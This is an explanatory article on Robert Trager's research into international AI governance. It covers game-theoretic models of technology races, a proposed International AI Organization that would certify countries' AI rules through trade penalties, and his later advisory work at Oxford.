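# Robert Trager's work on the international governance of AI

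## From the study of diplomacy to AI races (to 2023)

Robert F. Trager is a political scientist who studies how states might agree on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and keep to them. He is International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) at the University of Oxford. His writing on AI, most of it with co-authors, ranges from mathematical models of technology races to designs for international institutions.

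A few terms recur in that writing. Frontier AI means general-purpose models capable enough to pose significant risks to public safety. Civilian AI means all systems except those a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Compute is the hardware used to train or run a model, and the operations that hardware performs; researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities or of the knowledge needed to build them. Verification is how parties to an agreement determine whether the others are complying.

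### Posts and earlier research

Trager studied at Middlebury College and the London School of Economics and worked in investment banking at Lehman Brothers before starting a doctorate at Columbia University, according to *Robert Trager*, a profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. He later held a faculty position at Yale, an Olin Fellowship at Harvard and a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). From 2017 to 2021 he was assistant director for research at the Burkle Center for International Relations.

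Trager kept his role at GovAI when he moved from UCLA to Oxford. In December 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* profile still lists the GovAI role beside his Oxford posts, including a senior research fellowship at the Blavatnik School of Government. GovAI's *Robert Trager* page gives the same GovAI title alongside his UCLA professorship, so he evidently held the role before he left California. *Robert F. Trager*, an undated biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls him a senior researcher at GovAI, which was probably an earlier title. None of these profiles dates the appointments. The best evidence for when he moved is a November 2023 journal article that lists both UCLA and the Blavatnik School as his affiliations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures.

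Before working on AI, Trager mainly studied how states form beliefs about one another's intentions and how diplomacy contributes to those beliefs. In the two models of technology races he later developed with co-authors, hostility is a fixed number that both sides know. In the first model, each side can also see how far the other's technology has advanced. In the second, that progress may be hidden, so any uncertainty is about a rival's capabilities, not its intentions.

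### Leaders, laggards and the option to wait

Both race models draw on the same episode. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculation made this look very unlikely, but some physicists stayed uneasy until the Trinity test of 1945. The United States kept working on the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state in that position deploys a technology before learning to control it. In their model, two players compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In every period, each player has the same independent chance of moving up a level. Both then choose simultaneously whether to wait or deploy, and a player that deploys can pick any version of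 the technology up to the limit of its knowledge.

A more capable version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The risk is lower when a player deploys a version below the level it has reached. A player at level 2 runs the "full implementation risk" if it deploys its level-2 version and a smaller "partial" risk if it deploys level 1. A player still at level 1 runs the full risk with anything it deploys. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster, which gives players a reason to wait. If both deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the game.

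The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and each side's payoff in a disaster is −1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity and assume it lies between 0 and 1, so both sides would rather lose than suffer the disaster. The game can have several equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone). Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their results describe rivals who coordinate about as well as they can.

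Their first result is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their cases, enmity is 0.3 and one player is a level behind. When the full implementation risk is above about 20 per cent, nobody deploys while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the lesser version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds off, but players who draw level deploy the most powerful version they have. Below 17 per cent, everyone deploys at the limit of their knowledge from the start. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore removes the reason for restraint and raises the chance that the race ends in disaster. A further cut from 16 to 10 per cent does help, because everyone is already deploying at their limit.

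Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety gains until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less potent version safe enough to serve as a substitute. This advice applies only to technologies that states are currently declining to use. Where competitors already deploy the best technology they have, the same model implies that safety research lowers the risk. Safety research is also more likely to lower the risk when enmity is high, since bitter rivals deploy early anyway.

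The second result is that a race with a laggard can be more dangerous than a close one. This happens when the laggard has a usable weapon and strongly fears losing, because it then gambles at full risk. If it catches up, it can reach the same capability at the partial risk, and the danger falls. A laggard that is too weak to have much chance, or does not much mind losing, waits, and the race becomes dangerous when it catches up.

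Stafford and colleagues make this exact for certain ranges of the other parameters. The danger depends on enmity multiplied by "low-tech performance", the probability that deploying a level-1 version ends the race one way or the other. When this product is above some threshold, a gap is riskier than a tie. In a middle band, a tie is riskier. When the product is at or below twice the partial risk, there is no danger, because tied players do better to wait. If both wait, each expects to lose half the time, for an average loss of *e*/2. Deploying early removes that loss with a probability equal to low-tech performance, but causes a disaster with a probability equal to the partial risk. Waiting is better when the risk of disaster outweighs the expected loss avoided.

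In this model, greater enmity never reduces the risk, while the effect of almost every other factor depends on circumstances. Stafford and colleagues therefore favor institutions that build trust over efforts by third countries to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. *The IAEA Solution*, a companion paper by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities.

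### What rivals know about each other

In the first model each side always sees where the other stands. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Their race happens once, with no option to wait. Each of two states has a capability *x*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and an upper limit, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed one for one, so performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

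Pr(*i* wins) = e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m*·*k*ᵢ) + e^(*m*·*k*ⱼ))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* at 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, which is barely better than a coin toss. With *m* at 50 the same lead gives 99 per cent. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *η* to the loser, where *η* is again enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

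Emery-Xu and colleagues solve this game under three conditions. Each state's capability may be unknown even to itself, private (known only to itself), or public. When capabilities are private, capable states are careful because they expect to win anyway, and the danger comes from weak states that happen to meet other weak states. When capabilities are public, a state cuts safety if it sees that a rival's capability is close to its own, however capable it is.

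For example, suppose the race is fully decisive, so that the better performer always wins, with enmity at 0.8 and the two capabilities at 0.9 and 0.7. If capabilities are public and the leader wins with safety *s*, the laggard gets 0.2 × *s*, so it will cut its own safety as low as 0.2 × *s* to win. The leader has to match the performance the laggard can reach at that level of safety. Solving for *s* gives the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a 75 per cent risk of disaster. If capabilities are private, a state's safety is its own capability divided by one plus enmity, whoever it faces, so the leader's is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. The table applies the same formulas to a distant rival and to the average over all possible pairs.

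| Illustration: risk of disaster, fully decisive race, enmity 0.8 | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.7 (capabilities range from 0 to 2) | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 against 0.1 (same range) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs, range 0 to 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Average over all pairs, range 0 to 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |

So learning a rival's position raises the risk when the two turn out to be close and lowers it when they turn out to be far apart. The decisiveness of the race determines which effect dominates. As *m* falls, cutting corners brings less advantage, and close rivals who can see each other respond to that fastest. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6. As the last row of the table shows, private information can be worse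 even in a fully decisive race if the range of capabilities is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that the range must be large enough, but their abstract omits this condition.

The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Risk rises if the eventual loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, since each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

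The historical evidence in the paper is thinner than the mathematics. It consists of four cases, one for each combination of private or public information with a small or large gap. The most instructive is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, and the United States raced. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. That may be right, but much of what followed was a build-up of existing weapons, to more than 1,000 by 1965, and they distinguish such build-ups from races for a new technology. The cases show that the model can describe history, but they do not test it.

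### Where the two models disagree

The two papers reach conflicting conclusions about close races. In the first, a tie between bitter rivals can be safer than a lead for either side. In the second, a close race is the most dangerous kind if it is decisive and both sides can see that it is close. The difference seems to come from the choices that each model allows. Players in the first can wait for better knowledge, and capability comes in large steps, so a tied player who wants an edge must accept a big jump in risk. Players in the second cannot wait, and they can reduce safety by any amount, so each has a reason to go slightly lower than the other until little safety is left. The perfectly safe third level matters fairly little, since Stafford and colleagues got largely similar results without it.

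Neither paper settles the empirical question of whether AI is more like the first model or the second. Both assume that states deploy the technology, although companies build most frontier AI, and both fix in advance how fast each side can progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could make states believe a race is more decisive than it is, and cited expert opinion that transformative AI was still decades away. As of December 2026, that timetable looks much too slow, but the warning does not depend on it, because states in the model act on their beliefs about how much a small lead is worth.

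### The August 2023 interview

Trager discussed these themes for a wider audience in *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023), a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The topics included the incentives of governments and companies, the verification of agreements, and his forthcoming proposal for international certification of countries' AI rules.

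One subject was the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar problem: a leader who expects a frustrated laggard to gamble may deploy early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes an accident. Trager also discussed the track record of anticipatory regulation, meaning rules written before the harm they address appears. The second race model gives a reason to want such rules early. While progress is uncertain, being careful does little to hurt a state's chances in the race. The atomic bomb project became less cautious between 1939 and 1942, as its prospects became clearer.

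The interview ended with objections to governing AI at all. A sceptic could draw some from the models, in which sharing safety research or revealing capabilities backfires under certain conditions. Revealing capabilities backfires when hostile rivals turn out to be close in a decisive race. Sharing safety research backfires when it leads states to use a technology they had been avoiding, which is more likely when they are less hostile to each other.

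## The 2023 proposal to certify countries rather than companies

In the race models, states cut back on safety because they fear losing to a rival. In the summer of 2023, Trager co-wrote two papers on institutions that might ease that pressure, at least where companies build the technology. One surveys the options, and the other details a proposal for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies.

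### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments could create. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they comply. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and model access for safety work.

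All four proposed institutions have problems. The Commission would have little settled science to agree on. The Collaborative might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and the Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies where they do the most good. The Governance Organization would have to write standards faster than international bodies usually do and give states a reason to join.

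International regimes differ in how closely they monitor member countries. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries report on themselves. The international bodies for civil aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and action against money laundering (FATF) check whether each country has adequate rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. The IAIO would monitor countries in the same way. Inspecting large data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, would be more intrusive, and Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. They also suggested that states could refuse AI imports from countries without certification, an incentive that the later report relies on.

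### Why civilian AI comes first

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) give three reasons for excluding military and intelligence systems from their proposal. First, private companies were building most of the leading models. US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Second, governments were already debating domestic rules, so adding international rules looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and his colleagues hope that civilian rules will help with military AI later, because armed forces depend on civilian supply chains and regulators will have practice at monitoring.

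The standards would be minimum ones, aimed mainly at threats to public safety. Countries could go on disagreeing about privacy, for instance.

Under this scope, a government could shield a project from the IAIO by moving it into the defence ministry. The proposal therefore does more to address competition between companies, and between countries that use lax rules to attract companies, than the races between states in Trager's earlier models.

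### How certification would work

The plan assumes that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate at home. Some of them then establish the International AI Organization (IAIO), which writes standards together with national regulators and assesses whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already scores countries in a similar way, on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their statutes.

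Participating states, rather than the IAIO, impose the penalties. They ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to those countries. Certification would be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, since a state might still withhold chips from a certified rival for strategic reasons.

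Trager and colleagues leave the content of the standards open, but sketch one version in which every country must run three kinds of licence:

- Models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP need a licence for development and deployment. The developer tells the regulator in advance about the data, the training procedure and the hardware, and the developer or a third party evaluates the risks.
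- Companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute need a licence of their own, which depends on their security, their practice in sharing models and their record of compliance.
- Data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 high-end chips need a licence too. They must account for the chips they buy, protect the models they host, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed companies and projects.

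New liability rules would accompany the licences, because existing law in countries such as the United States makes it hard even to bring a case over many AI harms.

In a hypothetical case, a company in Country A, which the IAIO has certified, wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a rented data centre of 5,000 chips. The company needs one licence for itself and another for the model, and the data centre needs a third. A's regulator reviews the plan, checks that the training run took place on the declared hardware, and sets terms for release, including protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A manufacturer in certified Country B builds the model into a scanner, which it sells to hospitals in certified Country C. Customs officers in C let the scanner in because all the AI in it comes from certified countries, although nobody from the IAIO has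 examined the model.

If the company were instead in Country D, which has no certification, C would have to refuse the scanner, even though B made it and the company took exactly the same precautions. Chip exporters might also stop supplying D's data centres. The company could not fix this by being careful, so it would have to lobby D's government for better rules while B's manufacturer looked for another supplier. If D is too small or poor to build a regulator, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies as a service, but D would still have to impose any penalties itself.

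### Making enforcement a condition

In the weaker version of the plan, each state decides for itself whether to pass the trade bans. Punishment under international agreements often fails when it is left to individual states, because the state that cuts off trade bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each government would rather that someone else acted.

The stronger version requires a country to write the bans into its own law before it can be certified. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. This reverses the free-rider problem, because enforcement happens by default and the states that want to avoid it would have to organise.

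The same rule makes the regime vulnerable if a large member leaves. Suppose a small country does 40 per cent of its AI trade with Country E, 35 per cent with Country F and 25 per cent with the remaining members. If E leaves, the small country would lose 40 per cent of its trade by staying and 60 per cent by leaving, so on trade alone it would stay. If F also leaves, the small country would lose 75 per cent by staying and 25 per cent by leaving, so it would leave too, giving the other members less reason to stay. These numbers are illustrative, but Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a few key markets could start a cascade, after which the regime would fall back to its weaker version or collapse. They also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the outset, and point to parts of maritime regulation where it has worked.

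In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in other countries later.

### Aviation, and why not the IAEA

Trager and colleagues' most developed precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, and enforcement comes from national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assesses for itself whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China and the European Union have related rules. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia,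 Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

| Body | What it checks | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | States' oversight of aviation | Other states bar the country's airlines |
| IMO | States' compliance with shipping rules | Foreign ports detain or turn away its ships |
| FATF | States' laws on money laundering, and their effect | A place on a public "black" or "grey" list |
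| IAEA | Nuclear facilities and materials | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| IAIO (proposed) | States' AI rules and enforcement | Bans on AI imports, and perhaps on exports of chips |

Many calls for an international AI agency, including one from OpenAI's leaders in May 2023, use the IAEA as a model. Trager and colleagues see several problems with this model. International inspectors inside leading AI companies would learn technical secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA. Referrals to the Security Council are slow and political. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but an AI regime would have to cover the states that lead in AI.

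Horowitz and Kahn (2025) also reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, but they want separate governance for each sector, which is hard to reconcile with a single organisation for general-purpose models. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to say whether a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification or an international monopoly on advanced AI was the most feasible.

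### How good is the evidence?

As evidence that regimes of this kind work, Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also cite the rise in the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations, from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022.

Accidents per passenger have fallen enormously, but it is hard to credit much of the fall to certification. Aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting all improved over those 75 years, and the part of the system that the IAIO would copy arrived late. The FAA began assessing foreign countries in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits date from 1999. A useful test would compare countries before and after a bad audit or a US ban. Trager and colleagues write that much of the direct effect on safety comes from a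 wider network of regulators, airlines and airports, not from ICAO.

The FATF figure measures whether countries adopted the rules, not whether criminals laundered less money, and the report acknowledges in a footnote that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. Sceptics of the IAIO doubt that states would change their laws at all, though, and the figure is encouraging on that narrower point.

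The report also cites a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did better. This seems the most relevant evidence of the three, because it compares different kinds of agreement. But the study doesn't establish whether trade penalties made those treaties work or states simply find trade and finance easier to agree on.

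In a later paper, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study safety schemes that aviation and nuclear power companies set up for themselves, and argue that these industry groups were key to better safety. They draw four lessons from each industry and turn them into five recommendations for AI industry groups and two for national regulators. Their findings support looking to aviation for lessons, but not country certification in particular. ICAO also deserves less credit for safer flying if voluntary schemes deserve a good part of it.

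### Objections and replies

Concern about secrecy shaped the design most. Even if domestic regulators keep foreign inspectors away from the companies, whoever writes the standards may need to know how the best models work. To set a compute threshold well, for example, the IAIO would need some idea of how efficient the newest algorithms are. Trager and colleagues reply that many standards need no such knowledge, and that the IAIO could borrow the methods the IAEA adopted for handling national intelligence after the Gulf War: a few trusted staff, confidentiality agreements and private briefings for the director general. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. They concede that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer people, and that these procedures will not fully solve the problem.

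The great powers are also more divided over AI than they were over nuclear weapons, which all the states that had them wanted to keep from others. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with seats reserved for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, and possibly a legal form outside the United Nations. They add that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping powerful models from smaller actors who might threaten them. That is plausible, but rivals can want some agreement for these reasons and still refuse to let each other's officials judge their laws.

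Reserved seats worsen the legitimacy problem, because countries without advanced AI would be following rules that the leading countries had the most influence over. In return, they would get seats of their own, cheap monitoring and, Trager and his colleagues hope, wider access to safe AI. Starting with a small club of countries would be quicker, but Ho and colleagues warn that clubs can find it harder to enlist other countries later.

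The reply is thin on software. A customs officer can see an aircraft or a ship, but an AI model is a file, and a product may depend on one without showing any sign of it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls will have to keep evolving. They also mention techniques for marking digital files and tracing their origin, but these would do little about a seller who wanted to hide where a model came from.

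In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the import bans could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A panel may apply a "necessity test", which weighs the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to it, how far the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident about the importance of the interest, but accept that the ban's contribution and the available alternatives depend on the design. The ban would contribute little if uncertified software got through easily. Country D, in the example above, could also argue that certifying its careful company directly would restrict trade less than banning everything the company makes.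 Even then, the security exception might still permit the ban, since it gives governments wide room to decide what their security requires.

### The premises in 2026

The weakness over software matters more now that good models are free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capabilities index, puts the average lag since January at four months. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it behind only one closed rival, Claude Opus 5.5.

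Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations can host and modify the model themselves. A company in a certified country could therefore run an uncertified model on its own machines without importing anything an official would notice. The ban would still work on large firms that document their suppliers, but a club without China would struggle to keep Chinese models out of its members' products. Including China would raise a different problem, because rules against unauthorised copying of weights would probably mean giving up open releases of the most capable models.

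Export controls are also evaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, a change too small for any threshold on training compute to detect.

The thresholds are becoming outdated because better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of the compute needed to train a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that was exactly at the threshold in August 2023 would cost less than a fortieth as much in December 2026. If most of the saving comes from algorithms, an equally capable model would now fall well under the threshold. Trager and colleagues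 said regulators would have to adjust the threshold, but lowering it to keep up would require them to license far more developers. Gomes notes that the EU uses two thresholds. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP and uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide for counting a model as general-purpose.

The assumption that leading countries would regulate AI at home has held in Europe but largely failed in the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU is using market access as leverage, much as the 2023 report proposed, but it applies this pressure to companies and needs no certificate from their home countries. The Trump administration opposes strict regulation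 of AI. If the United States held to that position, it would be unlikely to earn certification under strict standards. The other members would then have to choose between banning products that contain American AI and lowering the standards until the United States passed.

No government has publicly taken up the proposal, and the IAIO does not exist. Trager and colleagues had asked states to set milestones at the global summit held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and to agree on the regime's structure within six months of it. States had reached no such agreement by May 2024. There was a precedent for such speed, since 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. But Trager and colleagues also noted that talks take much longer when groups of countries want different things.

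Researchers and companies have taken up the ideas more than governments have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites the report, and Microsoft (2024), which employed two of the co-authors, later studied the bodies that govern aviation, nuclear power and finance for lessons about AI. Chatham House (2026) suggests that one reason governments have been slower is that lasting international regimes more often follow disasters than foresight, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl. It adds that governing after a crisis works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place, which is an argument for building some parts of the IAIO, such as competent national regulators, before countries agree to the whole.

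## The Oxford initiative and its advice on summits and international bodies (2024 to 2026)

At Oxford, Trager and his colleagues spent less time designing a new institution and more time advising existing ones. Most of this work came out of AIGI, a programme of the university's Oxford Martin School, which funds research on global problems. The school launched AIGI together with programmes on net-zero emissions and critical metals. AIGI was running by the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when the university published Trager's reaction as AIGI's director.

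Trager leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) with Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and its researchers publish on both policy and machine learning. Recent entries in its *Publications* list include a paper on the G20 and access to compute, one on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), and others on verifying agreements.

### Claims of influence and what others confirm

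In *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the Oxford Martin School credits AIGI with informing policy discussions in the UN, the EU, the UK and the US, and mentions affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK AI Safety Institute. Those roles give people from AIGI a say inside regulators but do not show that any regulator adopted an AIGI proposal.

The best outside confirmation comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ITU thanks Trager and his team for advice on its AI Governance Dialogue, and Trager for moderating sessions. It also credits Sumaya Nur Adan of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) as the lead drafter of a white paper for the event. Trager had curated and moderated the first AI Governance Day at the 2024 summit, according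 to AIGI's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), which also mentions work with expert groups at UNESCO and the UN. The OECD does not describe Trager's role in its Expert Group on AI Futures.

AIGI's most prominent event was a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi, held with the think tanks Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation before India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026. India's IT ministry designated it an official pre-summit event, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). Attendees included the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, the head of the IndiaAI programme, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The panels covered governance and safety, inclusion, and the future of work. Trager and Henry de Zoete, an AIGI adviser who had led the UK's work on the Bletchley summit, also met officials and business leaders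 outside the dialogue.

The Oxford Martin School says this event helped set the summit's agenda. But speakers opened it by describing the themes India had chosen (people, planet and progress), and much of the discussion stayed close to them, so the event may well have followed the agenda more than it shaped it.

### Which problems need international rules

In an interview with Just Security in early 2024, Trager said that governments agreed to an extraordinary degree on principles for AI but had barely begun to decide how to act on them. He expected governments to diverge once they did, as they had over climate change.

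International cooperation is expensive, so it helps to know which problems justify it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper Trager co-wrote, look for four conditions that give states a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border externalities: harm from a system in one country reaches people in another.
- Regulatory arbitrage: companies can escape strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones.
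- Uneven capacity: some governments lack the staff or expertise to oversee AI themselves.
- Interoperability: everyone gains if different countries' rules and technical systems work together.

Dennis and colleagues apply these to nine areas of policy. They find strong benefits from cooperation in five: overseeing companies that provide compute, tracing where digital content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting protocols for managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that states should handle those four at home or with lighter coordination.

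Leaving privacy to individual states fits the 2023 certification proposal. Leaving chip policy to them is harder to reconcile with it, because the proposal relied partly on denying chips to uncertified countries. The two positions are compatible if each state controls its own chip exports and only the certificate is international.

The four conditions indicate what states would gain by cooperating, not whether they will. A government might accept that shared incident reports would make everyone safer and still refuse to tell a rival how its best models had failed. In *International AI Governance*, AIGI itself names competition between states as a main obstacle.

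At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Trager called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and compute providers to help governments detect attempts to avoid domestic rules, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). For instance, a developer could split its work among data centres in several countries so that no single regulator saw all of it.

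Companies at the same summit promised to publish policies defining which risks they would not run without extra safeguards. In an interview recorded two weeks later, *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?*, Trager (2024) called this useful but did not think regulation should stay voluntary. He noted that companies had also promised to let government safety institutes examine their models and had not always done so. He saw thresholds based on a model's size as a stopgap that regulators used because they had nothing better.

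When Just Security asked for one thing governments should do in 2024, Trager said the first idea that came to mind was to define the danger lines in companies' policies and specify the safeguards each one requires. He was also less suspicious than many critics when companies ask for regulation. Some are protecting their profits, he said, but others trust themselves to build AI safely and worry about their competitors.

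### Using British law to reach foreign companies

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), the UK government planned in 2024 to make AI companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the UK AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* lists Trager as a co-author of the paper. He and his co-authors argued that the Safety Institute should not become a regulator because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body.

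Most of the companies that the bill would cover were foreign. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which Trager also co-authored, suggests several ways the bill could affect these companies. One is a "London Effect", in which a company that follows British rules to sell in Britain finds it easier to follow them everywhere. The bill could also serve as an example, since few countries had rules for frontier AI and others might copy a good law.

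Britain would also rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators, much as countries would under jurisdictional certification, but without a central body to issue certificates. It would keep emergency powers to prevent harm directly. The law would apply to foreign companies only if their systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Developers of open-weight models are hard to regulate this way because their models' harms are difficult to trace back to them. Caputo and colleagues would offer them free safety evaluations to encourage them to take part.

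Two years later the UK has no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no one country could pass an AI law and that such a law might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

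Reynolds's objection is a serious problem for the London Effect, which works only if companies would rather follow British rules than leave the British market. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have themselves told MPs that the UK cannot count on continued access to the most advanced systems. The objection is weaker against relying on other countries' regulators, because a company that already complies at home would have little extra to do. But the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has no strict federal regulator for the UK to rely on.

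The closest measure to the planned bill is a clause that the government proposed in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Caputo and colleagues wanted direct powers over foreign companies mainly as a backstop, but Britain may end up with few other powers.

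### Scientific panels

Governments also find it harder to agree on international rules when they see the risks differently. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (August 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues used the example of climate change to argue that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards acting together. The UK had already led 28 countries and the EU in launching a scientific report on advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Pouget and colleagues favoured both a broad UN report, with member states closely involved, and a narrower annual report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI.

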